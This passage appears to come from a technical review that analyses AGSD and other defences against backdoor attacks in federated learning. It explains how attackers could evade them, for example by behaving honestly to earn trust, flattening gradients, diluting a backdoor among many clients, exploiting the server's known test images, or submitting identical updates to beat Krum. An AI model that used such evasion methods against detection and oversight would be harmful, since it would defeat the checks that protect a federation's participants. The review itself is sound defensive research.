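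Ali and colleagues attribute the losses to malicious updates that occasionally get through. In a run with out-of-distribution images and $\alpha = 0.5$, AGSD admitted malicious updates in round 38, and the attack success rate jumped while clean accuracy fell. AGSD then kept them out for several rounds, but admitted more in round 55. Training stopped in round 62, when the server reached its patience limit. Defences that regularly admit malicious updates avoid these swings because their models learn the backdoor steadily alongside the main task.

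This explanation is plausible, but clustering could also cause the instability without any attack. When clients hold different classes, the clusters may reflect those classes, and rejecting one would lose much of the training data for some traffic signs. The server may then accept a different cluster in the next round, pulling the model in another direction. A run with skewed data and no malicious clients would show how much damage this does, but the paper doesn't report one.

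The stopping rule may also make the backdoor results look better than they were. A run that ends in round 62 cannot have used the standard patience of 100 rounds. If the patience was 50, as in the tests of other settings, accuracy last improved around round 12, and the server restored that round's model. The 37% accuracy and 0% attack success in the table would then come from a barely trained model that predates the backdoor. In a real federation, the server would already have sent the backdoored model of round 38 to clients.

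Ali and colleagues also tested intra-client skew, which comes from the MESAS paper. AGSD did better here. With in-distribution images, its accuracy was 89% and no attacks succeeded. With out-of-distribution images, its accuracy was 86% and the attack success rate was 22%. The claim that any public images will work is therefore much weaker when client data is skewed.

AGSD seems to have had only one outside test, which also concerns skew. Lyu and colleagues compared their own defence, GeminiGuard, with nine others, including AGSD, under five kinds of skew. These included added image noise and unequal amounts of data across clients, neither of which Ali and colleagues had tried. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, where each client had images from only a fixed number of classes, IBA's success rate was 0.18% against GeminiGuard and above 10% against the baseline defences. AGSD had limited IBA to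 6–9% in the original tests with evenly divided data.

This result comes from the developers of a competing defence, so it is not a neutral replication. They classify AGSD as a defence that analyses model weights, which describes its clustering but leaves out the perturbed images. Even so, they similarly conclude that skew makes honest updates look more like malicious ones. Their threat model assumes that fewer than half of all clients are malicious, so their criticism doesn't depend on an unusually powerful attacker.

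### Attacks that try to hide the symptoms

Ali and colleagues also tested five attacks, each designed to suppress something AGSD relies on. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate on GTSRB when malicious clients poisoned 25% of their data.

| Signal the attack tries to suppress | Attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Flame | AGSD, in-distribution | AGSD, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
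| Uniform predictions | Several triggers and target classes | 89 / 28 | 89 / 18 | 90 / 22 | 85 / 12 | 86 / 7 |
| High confidence | Soft labels | 90 / 100 | 90 / 92 | 92 / 100 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 7 |
| Distance from clean updates | Trigger divided among clients | 95 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 86 / 0 | 90 / 5 |
| Distance from clean updates | Parameters kept near a clean model | 88 / 100 | 88 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 90 / 1 | 90 / 0 |
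| Sensitivity to FGSM | Adversarial training | 21 / 20 | 87 / 12 | 85 / 12 | 86 / 0 | 67 / 0 |

The attack with several target classes should make a backdoored model's predictions more varied. But its success rate was only 28% under plain averaging, so reducing it to 7–12% with AGSD is a modest achievement. At higher poisoning rates, AGSD did not always do better than other defenses. When malicious clients poisoned 65% of their data, the success rate was 4% against Flame and 14% against AGSD with in-distribution images.

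Oddly, more poisoning did not strengthen this attack. Under plain averaging, its success rate was 22–28% in every run except one in which the model collapsed. The paper does not explain how success is measured with several target classes. If only one of them was counted, the rate would be low even if every trigger worked.

Later attacks of this kind appear stronger. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) measures success as an average over all triggers. Against the Flame defense, its attack clearly outperformed one that divides a trigger among clients. An attack this strong would better test whether AGSD depends on a single target class.

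The soft-label attack is a more useful test because it succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging. AGSD reduced its success rate to between 0% and 7% at all poisoning rates. However, confidence has a weight of at most 0.33 in the trust index, so suppressing it leaves the main signal intact. The result shows that AGSD can work without high confidence, but not what happens when predictions also become varied. In one of these runs, AGSD's clean accuracy fell to 78%. Ali and colleagues found that accuracy dropped markedly whenever malicious updates got through.

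Both attacks on the distance between updates also had a success rate of 100% under plain averaging, and AGSD reduced that rate to 5% or less. This supports AGSD's clustering method. But neither attack tries to change how the malicious models respond to perturbed images, so the server could still use those responses to choose between the clusters.

Adversarial training comes closest to attacking the perturbation test directly. It teaches the malicious model to classify FGSM-perturbed images correctly, which should make its predictions as varied as those of an honest model. But the attack failed even under plain averaging, with no defence, where its success rate was only 20% and the global model's accuracy fell to 21%. The 0% success rate against AGSD is therefore little evidence of how AGSD would handle an attacker who combines this kind of robustness with a working backdoor. Against this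 attack, AGSD with out-of-distribution images was also less accurate than multi-Krum (67% compared with 87%).

According to Ali and colleagues, an attacker can defeat AGSD only if its updates end up in the same cluster as honest ones and its trust indices are at least as high as theirs. None of the five attacks is designed to meet both conditions, and none optimises the trust index directly.

### Good behaviour for 30 rounds

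An attacker can also try to build up trust before it attacks. In one GTSRB run, the malicious clients submitted honest updates for the first 30 rounds and backdoored ones afterwards. AGSD accepted these clients at first, but once they began the attack, their trust indices dropped and their histories started to decline.

However, thirty rounds is a short time. The server sampled only 10% of the clients per round, so a typical malicious client had taken part about three times and began the attack with three points or fewer. About 4% of clients would not have taken part at all.

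An attacker that behaved honestly for longer before attacking could build up a much higher trust score. Over 200 honest rounds, a client takes part about 20 times and can earn up to 20 points. At a loss of 0.34 points per rejection, losing all 20 would take 59 rejections, or about 590 rounds, which is longer than the entire simulation. Ali and colleagues report the trust scores for the 30-round test but not the attack success rate.

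### The missing ablation

Ali and colleagues credit AGSD's success to its clustering, trust index and trust history and, in the tests against adaptive attacks, to the noise it adds. They do not report an ablation, which would remove one part at a time to measure its effect, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from transferred perturbations.

AGSD admitted almost no malicious updates in the visible-trigger test, and the perturbations must have contributed to this result. Clustering produces two groups without indicating which is malicious, and choosing the larger one would be wrong in the roughly 25% of rounds with a malicious majority. The trust history could not have produced the result alone, because it depends entirely on the trust index and the choice of cluster.

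The perturbation test may still have been wrong in some rounds. With trust indices like those in the four-client example, the server could choose the wrong cluster three times out of ten and still eventually exclude most malicious clients.

Such a failure occurred in one of the GTSRB runs around round 80, when malicious clients had higher trust indices than honest ones for several rounds. The server selected the malicious clients' cluster, so their histories rose while those of the honest clients fell. The server still excluded the malicious updates, but only because those clients' histories were still negative. It also excluded the honest updates because it had rejected their cluster, so the global model presumably made no progress. If the reversal had lasted long enough, AGSD would have started accepting the malicious updates.

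An ablation could also replace the adversarial perturbations with random noise, or leave the images unchanged. A backdoored traffic-sign model might favour the target class even on an unperturbed photograph of a frog. DeepSight similarly examines the outputs of client models on random inputs (Fang and Chen, 2023, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*). If AGSD worked equally well without perturbations, transferability would have little to do with its success.

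### Evidence from attacks on other defences

Fang and Chen's experiments show why a defence's success against existing attacks is weak evidence that it is secure. Their attack, F3BA, changes a small proportion of the model's least important parameters while optimising the trigger. They tested it against seven defences of three types, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and the data was divided unevenly among the clients.

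Three of the defences try to remove a backdoor by refining the global model, and F3BA got past all of them on both datasets. Three others, including DeepSight, limit or exclude suspicious updates. On Tiny-ImageNet, these stopped Neurotoxin and the attack that divides a trigger among clients, both of which AGSD later withstood, but they did not stop F3BA. DeepSight failed because its clustering was unstable with skewed data, a weakness that AGSD may share.

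Bulyan, one of these three defences, was initially more successful. Fang and Chen then changed how F3BA selected parameters and made the malicious updates less conspicuous, and the attack succeeded. Testing only the original version would have made Bulyan look much safer than it was.

Bulyan's protection also depended on the number of attackers. Bulyan was configured for at most four malicious clients out of 20. With two, the attack success rate was about 10% on both datasets. With four, still within that limit, the rate was 61% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Tiny-ImageNet. With eight, it was 89% and 100%, and clean accuracy was 7 to 10 points lower than with two.

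The seventh defence, CRFL, clips the model's parameters and adds random noise to them. With enough noise, CRFL stopped F3BA in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy. Fang and Chen conclude that there is "no panacea" for backdoor attacks. They recommend Bulyan or CRFL only when accuracy is already sufficient or less important.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reached similar conclusions with other attacks. It describes adaptive attacks on several types of defence, which easily broke every existing defence evaluated in the paper. Defences that combined several protective layers often did better than single defences but were still vulnerable. AGSD also combines several layers, but this doesn't guarantee that it would withstand similar attacks.

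Gradual attacks pose a different problem for AGSD, because the symptoms it looks for are faint when a backdoor is weak. Each update may therefore give the server very little to detect. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that introduces its backdoor slowly. The attack evaded ten defences with a success rate above 90%, and it could work with 0.1% of the clients if the attacker persisted for enough rounds.

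Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, challenge the more basic assumption that a backdoor creates distinctive features inside the network. Most backdoor attacks do create them, because they train the model to associate a trigger directly with the target label. The SPA attack instead makes the features of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images from the target class. It remained effective for 1,000 rounds after the attacker had left.

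Such a model may lack the strong shortcut that is supposed to cause adversarial bias. But Zhu and colleagues derive their trigger from adversarial noise, so AGSD's perturbations might closely resemble the trigger and reveal the backdoor. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

Ali and colleagues did not test AGSD against F3BA or A3FL, although both attacks were available before AGSD appeared in 2024. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced A3FL, which adapts its trigger to the changing global model. Dao and colleagues later found that none of the robust-aggregation defences they tested could reliably stop attacks with such optimised triggers. AGSD did resist IBA, which also optimises its trigger.

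As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack designed against AGSD or an independent replication of its main results. Some later comparisons also leave it out, including those in *MARS* (2025), which compares a new defence with eight others and plain averaging, and *FedBAP* (2025), whose defence also uses adversarial perturbations. The lack of a published attack may therefore only mean that few researchers have tried to break AGSD.

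## Transferred perturbations against direct tests of each client model

AGSD's server could attack each client's model directly, using that model's own gradients, instead of transferring perturbations from the provisional aggregate. Ali and colleagues justify the transfer on the grounds that it takes less computation, but they report no experiment that compares it with a direct attack. The computation each test needs is easy to estimate. Which test detects more backdoors must largely be inferred, although several related defences do test client models individually.

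### The cost of each test

To compute a gradient, the server runs a model forwards to get its answers, then backwards to find how the loss changes with each pixel. The two passes together take roughly as much work as three forward passes, or somewhat less if the server skips the parameter gradients, which it doesn't need here.

Suppose $c$ clients take part in a round, the attack takes $k$ steps, and there are $K$ classes. The table counts gradient computations over the whole held-out set, so the number of images affects every row equally. The last column adds one forward pass per client to score the answers. The final row doesn't need this pass because its score is the size of the reconstructed trigger.

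| Test | Gradient computations | With $c=10$, $k=20$, $K=43$ | Total work, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the aggregate, transferred | $1$ | 1 | 13 |
| PGD on the aggregate, transferred | $k$ | 20 | 70 |
| FGSM on each client's model | $c$ | 10 | 40 |
| PGD on each client's model | $kc$ | 200 | 610 |
| Trigger inversion on the aggregate, then tried on each client | $kK$ | 860 | 2,590 |
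| Trigger inversion on each client's model | $kcK$ | 8,600 | 25,800 |

The figures for trigger inversion are probably low, since reconstructing a trigger usually takes many more than 20 steps.

With ten clients, transferred FGSM takes about a third of the total work of direct FGSM. The ratio of direct to transferred work is $4c/(c+3)$ for $c$ clients, so adding clients doesn't raise it much, and it always stays below four. With 20-step PGD, direct testing takes nearly nine times as much work as transfer, because it runs the 20 steps on ten models instead of one.

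Ali and colleagues left PGD for future work and warned that stronger attacks would take more computation. With transfer, however, the extra steps run only on the aggregate model, so transferring a 20-step PGD attack would take less than twice as much computation as direct FGSM.

Suppose 100 clients split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 equally, so that each has 500. If ten clients train in a round and each makes two passes over its data, they compute 10,000 single-image gradients. Testing their ten models directly on 50 held-out images takes another 10,000 with 20-step PGD, but 500 with FGSM. Direct FGSM would therefore add only about 5% to the round's gradient computations, although the server has to do this work alone while the clients wait. The added computation is a good reason to avoid direct PGD or trigger inversion on every model, but a rather weak reason to avoid direct FGSM.

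### AGSD's measured running time

Ali and colleagues report that a round with AGSD took almost as long as one with rival defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but about five times as long on GTSRB. They attribute the difference to GTSRB's larger images and greater number of classes, which slow the adversarial attack.

The numbers don't support this explanation well. A 45 × 45 GTSRB image has 2,025 pixels, about twice the 1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image. Both tasks use ResNet-18, and AGSD perturbs only 50 images by default. Going from 10 classes to 43 adds about 17,000 parameters to the last layer of a network with about 11 million. The extra classes don't add gradient computations either, because AGSD's attack doesn't target each class in turn.

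Suppose the test added 10% to the length of a CIFAR-10 round. Doubling the pixels would roughly double the work of both the test and training, so the test should still add about 10%. Even if training took no longer, the test would add only 20%. To make a round five times as long, the test would have to take four times as long as everything else in the round combined.

The paper doesn't break down the round time, so the cause of the fivefold gap is unknown. Slow image loading or a different way of batching the perturbations could produce it. The gap may therefore be due more to the implementation than to the method, and it shouldn't be treated as a measure of the overhead of transferring perturbations.

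### When one backdoor is diluted among ten updates

If only one of ten updates contains a backdoor, averaging may weaken it so much that the perturbations miss it.

At a given pixel, let $\alpha$ be the gradient that the aggregate would have without a backdoor, and $\beta$ the amount that the backdoor adds to the gradient of a malicious client's model. If $p$ of the $c$ clients submit the same backdoor and the updates are small, the aggregate's gradient is approximately

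$$\alpha + \frac{p}{c}\,\beta$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = -1$, the gradient in a malicious client's model is −0.7, so a direct FGSM attack would darken the pixel. With one malicious client in ten, the aggregate's gradient is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and FGSM brightens the pixel instead. The sign changes only when more than three of the ten clients are malicious.

FGSM partly counteracts dilution because it uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. If $\alpha$ is nearly zero, even a tenth of $\beta$ decides the sign, and the pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$. This could easily happen in a dark corner that ordinary images leave empty, where attackers in simulations often put the trigger. How much of a backdoor remains after averaging therefore depends on where the trigger is and what else the model uses those pixels for.

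AGSD's main tests barely cover this problem. With 45% malicious clients, a round includes 4.5 of them on average, so the backdoor keeps almost half its strength. If 10% of clients are malicious, as Dao and colleagues assume, about 61% of the rounds with any malicious client have exactly one. Ali and colleagues also tested a share of 1% and found that the attack rarely succeeded. But a lone client that doesn't enlarge its update has little effect even on an undefended model, so this result doesn't show that the perturbations exposed the client.

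A successful defence may even make dilution worse. If the server has kept the backdoor out of the global model so far, the aggregate contains only as much of the backdoor as the current round's malicious clients have added. Had some earlier malicious updates got through, the global model would already contain part of the backdoor, which averaging wouldn't dilute.

A direct attack avoids the problem because it uses the full gradient of the client's own model. It is also better supported, since Mu and colleagues attacked the backdoored models directly. No published experiment shows that perturbations computed on a nearly clean model have the same effect on a backdoored one.

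### Shared and separate tests

Transferring perturbations takes less computation than testing each model directly, and it also means that every client's model classifies the same images. If one model assigns 48 of the 50 to a single class and another spreads them over ten, the difference must come from the models. *FedDefender* (2023) describes a similar method without adversarial perturbations, which runs the clients' models on a common synthetic input and compares their responses.

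Direct attacks test each model on its own set of images, and their strength varies between models. The same $\varepsilon$ raises the loss much more in a model with large gradients than in one with small gradients. A direct attack will also find the weaknesses of an honest client that has trained only on 3s and 8s. A low score could therefore reflect a client's data, its training settings or a backdoor.

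A malicious client can also tamper with its own gradients. For example, it can multiply all the parameters of its model's last layer by 1,000. The model still chooses the same class for every image, but the computer now rounds that class's probability to 1. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero for correctly classified images, so FGSM leaves them unchanged. The model still classifies them correctly, and its varied answers look like an honest client's.

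A limit on the size of updates would catch this crude version, but a client might achieve something similar by training its model so that the loss is flat around ordinary images. Transferred perturbations are much harder to disable this way because they use the gradients of an average in which the client has a small share, so the averaging dilutes the sabotage as well as the backdoor.

### FedGame: one reconstructed trigger for all clients

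*FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) combines a shared test with a search for the trigger. As in AGSD, the server averages all the updates into an auxiliary model that may contain the backdoor. It then applies a trigger-inversion method such as Neural Cleanse to this one model to estimate the trigger and target class. The server adds the estimated trigger to its clean images and runs every client's model on them.

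Each client gets a "genuine score" $p_i$, which is the share of these images that its model does *not* assign to the suspected target class:

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x \oplus \delta) = y_\delta\big]$$

Here $D_s$ is the server's set of clean images, $x \oplus \delta$ is an image with the reconstructed trigger, and $y_\delta$ is the suspected target class. The server weights each update by its score when it forms the new global model. If two honest clients each have a score of 0.95 and two malicious ones each have a score of 0.03, each honest client has a weight of about 48% and each malicious one about 1.5%.

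On CIFAR-10, the enlarged-update attack succeeded less than 13% of the time against Jia and colleagues' method and more than 95% of the time against the defences they compared it with. Malicious clients' scores were almost always zero after a few rounds, so the weighting effectively excluded them. They also report that the method still works when 80% of the clients are malicious. Like AGSD, it doesn't choose clients by majority.

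FedGame's score is easier to interpret than AGSD's. AGSD penalises a model that favours *any* class, which can include the honest client with only 3s and 8s. If the reconstructed trigger points to class 7, FedGame counts only predictions of 7, so that client's preference for 3 doesn't count against it. But FedGame depends on finding a single pattern that works on many images, so it would probably do badly against attacks such as WaNet.

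Dilution affects both methods. If the auxiliary model barely contains the backdoor, the inversion will still return its best candidate patch and class. That patch would probably fool honest and malicious models at similar rates, so their weights would be roughly equal and the server would in effect be doing plain averaging. This would do little harm to honest clients, but the backdoor would enter the global model. Over several rounds, it might become strong enough for the server to detect.

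FedGame models the attacker and server as players in a game, each responding to the other. The attacker chooses how much of its data to poison. Poisoning more data strengthens the backdoor but lowers the client's score, so the attacker estimates the score on its own data and looks for the best trade-off. This is a more demanding test than a fixed poisoning rate. The theorem bounding how far an attack can move the global model is less useful, because it assumes a strongly convex loss (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), which deep networks don't have.

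Ali and colleagues did not include FedGame among the six defences they compared with AGSD, even though it is the closest in design.

### DeTrigger: gradients of every model for every class

*DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses each client's own gradients to reconstruct triggers with less computation. The input gradient of a backdoored model should contain traces of the trigger along with details specific to the image. If the server averages the gradients over several images, the details should fade and the trigger should remain. In a small trial with five honest and five malicious clients, the trigger's four white bars were visible in the averaged gradients of all five backdoored models.

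For every client and every class, the server computes the input gradients on a few clean images and keeps the parts that push the model towards that class. It averages and rescales them, then discards everything below half the maximum. It pastes the remaining pattern into the images and repeats the calculation to sharpen the pattern. With ten clients and 43 classes, this takes 430 gradient computations per repetition and gives 430 candidate triggers.

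The server then looks for compact candidates by measuring their total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A low value suggests a patch. For example, a white 4 × 4 square on a black background has a total variation of 16, because 16 pairs of neighbours differ, while sixteen separate white pixels have one of 64.

These scores are hard to compare across clients. When the clients' data was uneven, some clean models fell below the threshold and some backdoored ones stayed above it. Lee and colleagues therefore added a check that relies on transfer. The server pastes each suspicious pattern into clean images and clears the model if its predictions don't change. It then tries the confirmed triggers on all the remaining models. Each trigger comes from a single client's model, before averaging can dilute it, and can expose backdoors in other clients' models.

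DeTrigger keeps the models it flags but sets to zero the parameters that respond most strongly to the trigger. Lee and colleagues show why this can matter with a case in which only the malicious clients had images of the digits 7 to 9. Excluding those clients stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy on these digits to 38%, compared with 90% under plain averaging. AGSD would lose accuracy in the same way whenever it excludes a client with rare data.

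The paper's best-known figure, a speed-up of up to 251 times, is relative only to Neural Cleanse, one of the slowest possible choices. A round with 50 clients took about 0.71 seconds with DeTrigger, which implies about three minutes with Neural Cleanse. Replacing the average with the median was 4.6 times faster than DeTrigger, and leaving out extreme values was 2.9 times faster, though both of these simple rules gave less protection. The paper did not compare DeTrigger with transferred perturbations.

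Lee and colleagues tested only patch triggers, with 25 malicious clients out of 100 in the main experiments. On larger photographs with ResNet-18, the reconstructed trigger was no longer clearly recognisable, although pruning still weakened the backdoor. They discussed triggers with a high total variation that might escape detection, but did not test them. An invisible trigger spread over the whole image would pose the same difficulty.

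### Unlearning each client's model

Other direct tests change the model instead of the images. *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) introduced a defence called MASA that makes each client's model forget its task. The server adjusts the model's parameters to raise its loss on a set of clean, labelled images, then rejects clients whose models forget unusually fast.

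The intuition is that some parameters of a backdoored model serve mainly the trigger and are barely active on clean images, so unlearning acts on the other parameters and the model loses its ordinary knowledge sooner than a clean model does. This is unproven, but in a trial with two malicious clients out of six, the backdoored models had clearly higher losses on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

By default, the server uses 500 images and goes through them five times for each client. It adds up the losses along the way to get a total $A_i$ and computes

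$$\frac{A_i - \mathrm{median}(A)}{\mathrm{sd}(A)}$$

The defense rejects clients with a score of 1 or more. With evenly divided CIFAR-10 data and 20% malicious clients, the average success rate of three attacks was 0.9%, compared with almost 100% under plain averaging. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

Uneven data again makes the individual scores hard to compare, because a model can only forget what it has learned. Xu and colleagues therefore mix each client's update with the average update before the test, giving the client's update a weight of $\lambda$ and the average a weight of $1-\lambda$. The table gives the percentage of clients accepted on unevenly divided CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks.

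| $\lambda$ | Honest clients accepted | Malicious clients accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no mixing) | 98.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 (default) | 98.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 94.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 6.6 |

This is the closest available measurement of the trade-off between separate and shared tests, although it doesn't test adversarial perturbations. Some mixing made the scores easier to compare and nearly halved the number of malicious clients that went undetected. Too much mixing hid the distinctive features of each model, and the server rejected many honest clients.

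MASA depends on an honest majority in each round. If six of ten clients are malicious and have similar losses, the median is a malicious client's loss. The malicious clients then score about zero and the honest ones score below zero, so the server accepts all ten. In AGSD's standard setting, this would happen in about a quarter of the rounds.

It also needs more images than AGSD. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, the attack success rate was 0.8% with 500 images, 6.8% with 125, 60% with 100, and almost 100% with 50, the number AGSD typically uses. The images must resemble the clients' data, but images from a generative model worked about as well as real ones.

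*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the requirement to ten images with a method called SURA. The server reuses the same ten images for 12 unlearning steps. Batch normalisation stores running averages of a network's internal signals, and unlearning shifts these averages as well as the parameters, which blurs the difference between clients. SURA therefore restores the global model's averages before measuring the final loss, but keeps the changes to the parameters.

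With 12 steps and ten images, the correction reduced the attack success rate from 29% to 0.8%. In the main comparison, which used very uneven CIFAR-100 data and four malicious clients out of 20, the average success rate of six attacks was 0.5% against SURA, 80% against MASA with ten images, and 0.4% against MASA with 500 images.

SURA did much worse on CIFAR-10 with a different network, averaging 26%. Kim and colleagues had kept the settings chosen for CIFAR-100, including the rejection threshold. MASA with 500 images averaged 49% in the same comparison. Xu and colleagues had reported under 1% for two attacks on the same dataset, with the same type of network and degree of skew. The different mix of attacks may explain part of the gap, but untuned settings probably matter too. Direct tests seem to need tuning for each task, which is hard for a server without known attackers.

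The two methods also give the best timings for direct tests. With MASA and 500 images, a round took 1.48 times as long as plain averaging. With SURA, it took 1.16 times as long. During unlearning, the server processed 50,000 images in 800 steps for MASA and only 2,400 images in 240 steps for SURA. The time depended mainly on the number of steps. A step on ten images took about as long as one on 60, presumably because such small batches leave most of a graphics processor idle. Shrinking the held-out set therefore reduces the time by less than it reduces the number of images processed.

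SURA's worst result came from an attacker that knew the server's ten images. By adjusting both the direction and the size of its update, the attacker reached a success rate of 95%, compared with 0.4% for the same attack without the images. AGSD may have a similar weakness, because an attacker that knew the 50 held-out images could approximate the perturbations and train its model to give varied answers to them. A server that takes its images from a public dataset should at least keep its selection secret, and could draw new images each round.

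### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The published figures can't show whether transferred or direct perturbations detect more backdoors. AGSD was tested with 45% malicious clients and 50 held-out images, while MASA was tested with 20% and 500. The two methods also turn scores into decisions differently, and AGSD adds clustering and a trust history.

An experiment could avoid most of this by saving all the client models from a set of training runs and applying both tests to the same models. In live training, a mistake in one round changes the global model, so the two tests would soon be examining different client updates. Both tests would also use the same held-out images and scoring rule. The simplest measure would be how often a malicious client scores worse than an honest one from the same round, before any clustering or trust history is applied.

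A transferred perturbation usually has less effect than a direct one of the same size, so using a single perturbation size $\varepsilon$ would favour one of the tests. The experimenter should tune $\varepsilon$ for each test on separate runs, then keep it fixed across attacks. The two tests should also have comparable running times, which would mean comparing direct FGSM with transferred PGD as well as transferred FGSM.

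To measure dilution, the experiment should vary the share of malicious clients in a round from one in ten to a majority. It could also compute perturbations on the previous global model, which contains none of the current updates. If these worked as well as perturbations from the provisional aggregate, the backdoor's presence in the aggregate would not matter much. Rounds without an attack, at several levels of skew, would show how often each test flags an honest client. The attacker should know which test the server uses, since it could evade the direct test by distorting gradients, or the transferred test by using a single malicious client that acts slowly over many rounds.

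## Comparison with other defences

Most defences against federated backdoors work without perturbing images. Some examine the parameters that clients submit. Others compare client models' responses to ordinary images, or ask clients to judge the result of a training round. Still others accept every client and try to make the global model harder to backdoor.

### Weights and directions of updates

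Multi-Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together. The server receives $n$ updates, of which at most $f$ are assumed to be malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then averages the updates with the lowest totals.

A minority of attackers can beat this rule by submitting nearly identical updates. Suppose seven honest updates all lie 10 units from one another, and four malicious clients submit the same update, 15 units from every honest one. With $n=11$ and $f=4$, the server scores each update on its five nearest neighbours. An honest update scores 5 × 10² = 500. A malicious update has three copies at distance zero and scores 2 × 15² = 450, so the server ranks it above the honest updates even though it is an outlier.

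Dao and colleagues tested plain Krum, which keeps only the best-scoring update. When all the attackers enlarged their updates and submitted them in a single round on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 75.8%. It was only 5.1% under repeated poisoning with a fixed pattern.

FLAME compares the directions of the updates instead of their distances. The server groups them by cosine similarity, rejects the small groups, clips the remaining updates and adds noise. An honest client with unusual data can easily end up in a small group, while an attacker can stay in the large one by turning its update towards the direction of the honest updates. MESAS is meant to prevent such evasion by checking several statistics of each update at once, such as its length, its direction and the variance of its parameters, because an attacker who corrects one of them may disturb another.

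FedMAST, introduced in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, September 2026), takes the same idea much further. The server computes 22 features of each update and scores how far each feature lies from the round's median. A second score considers four pairs of features together. For example, an attacker can keep its whole update close to earlier ones while concentrating the change in a late layer, so the server combines the deviations of the two corresponding features, $z_a$ and $z_b$, into $\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$. A third score compares the update with those accepted in earlier rounds. The server normally rejects a client if at least two of the three scores are too high.

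A separate check follows each client over time. It measures whether the client's updates are spread over more directions in parameter space than other clients' updates, which gives a signed score $s$ for each appearance. The server keeps a running average:

$$D \leftarrow 0.7\,D + 0.3\,s$$

Averaging makes a small but persistent drift easier to see. If a client scores 1 every time, its average stays at 1. If its scores vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the average settles at $\sqrt{0.3/1.7}$, or about 0.42.

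FedMAST needed this check to catch most updates from LGA, an attack that aligns malicious updates with honest ones layer by layer. With the check, FedMAST caught 99.7% of LGA's updates, and the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time. Without it, FedMAST caught 29.6%, and the attack succeeded 24.1% of the time. FLAME accepted about half of LGA's updates, and the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. But the check applies only after a client has appeared five times. A client that takes part in one round out of ten needs about 50 rounds to do so, and one that returns under a new identity starts again.

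FedMAST also rejects many honest clients. In LGA tests with three levels of skew, it rejected between 24% and 29% of honest updates, and the five clients it rejected most often had more than 80% of their updates rejected. In one run, Subramanian and colleagues found that the clients it kept rejecting did not have unusual mixes of classes. The rejections hardly reduced the model's accuracy, but a hospital with rare cases would have little reason to stay in a federation that discards most of its updates.

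The group also built an attack against its own defence. The attacker makes malicious changes only in the layers that matter most to the backdoor, blends its update with simulated honest ones, and adds noise to the other layers to hide where the changes are concentrated. FedMAST rejected all of these updates. This is a better test than most defences receive, although the attacker could not see the server's thresholds or client histories. The main experiments started with records of 50 rounds without an attack. In a run without such records, the attack success rate was about 20% in the first two rounds, after which FedMAST rejected every malicious update. Subramanian and colleagues cite AGSD but did not test it.

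### How models represent images

Comparing parameters becomes harder as models grow, and two models with different parameters can behave alike. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) therefore compare outputs in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*. The server runs each client's model on 100 clean images per class and computes the cosine distance between the output vectors for every pair of images. The resulting table shows which images the model treats as similar.

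Suppose the server uses only three images, two of cats and one of a truck. An honest model might have a distance of 0.1 between the cats and 0.9 between each cat and the truck. A second honest model might have distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0. The two sets of distances are perfectly correlated, so the Pearson distance between the models (one minus the correlation) is zero. If a backdoored model has distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its Pearson distance from the first model is 0.67.

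The server then computes each client's local outlier factor, which compares how densely other clients surround it with how densely they surround its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and the server typically rejects clients with values above 1.5. It repeats the calculation after each rejection, because removing the most obvious attackers can expose others.

In tests with ten clients, up to 40% of them malicious, the method had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 on evenly divided data and 0.97 on mildly skewed data. With repeated attacks and 40% malicious clients, the attack success rate was at most 2.6% on images and 4.9% on text. Working on text is an advantage over AGSD, which makes small pixel changes that have no direct equivalent for words.

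In the image experiments, however, honest clients trained for five passes over their data and malicious ones for ten, so part of the difference between their models may come from longer training. The server also needs an estimate of how much honest clients normally differ, which Zhang and colleagues obtain from early rounds, assuming that nobody attacks then. They argue that an attacker who imitates honest models closely enough to avoid detection would be too weak to plant a backdoor, but report no experiment with such an attacker.

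FeRA, the defence in *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025), examines the layer just before classification. It runs each client's model and the previous global model on 64 images and subtracts one set of activations from the other, which shows how local training moved the representation of each image. In the paper's experiments, backdoored clients moved the representations more uniformly than honest clients did, with 68% lower variance on average along the five main directions.

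The low variance that FeRA looks for resembles adversarial bias, since both are a loss of variety, but FeRA measures it on unperturbed images. It flags clients that combine low variance, poor alignment with the global model and high similarity to another client. By default, this means the lowest half of clients for variance, the lowest half for alignment and the highest 40% for similarity. If the three measures were independent, about 10% of honest clients would meet all three conditions by chance. FeRA reduces flagged clients' updates to a tenth of their size instead of rejecting them, which makes such mistakes less harmful.

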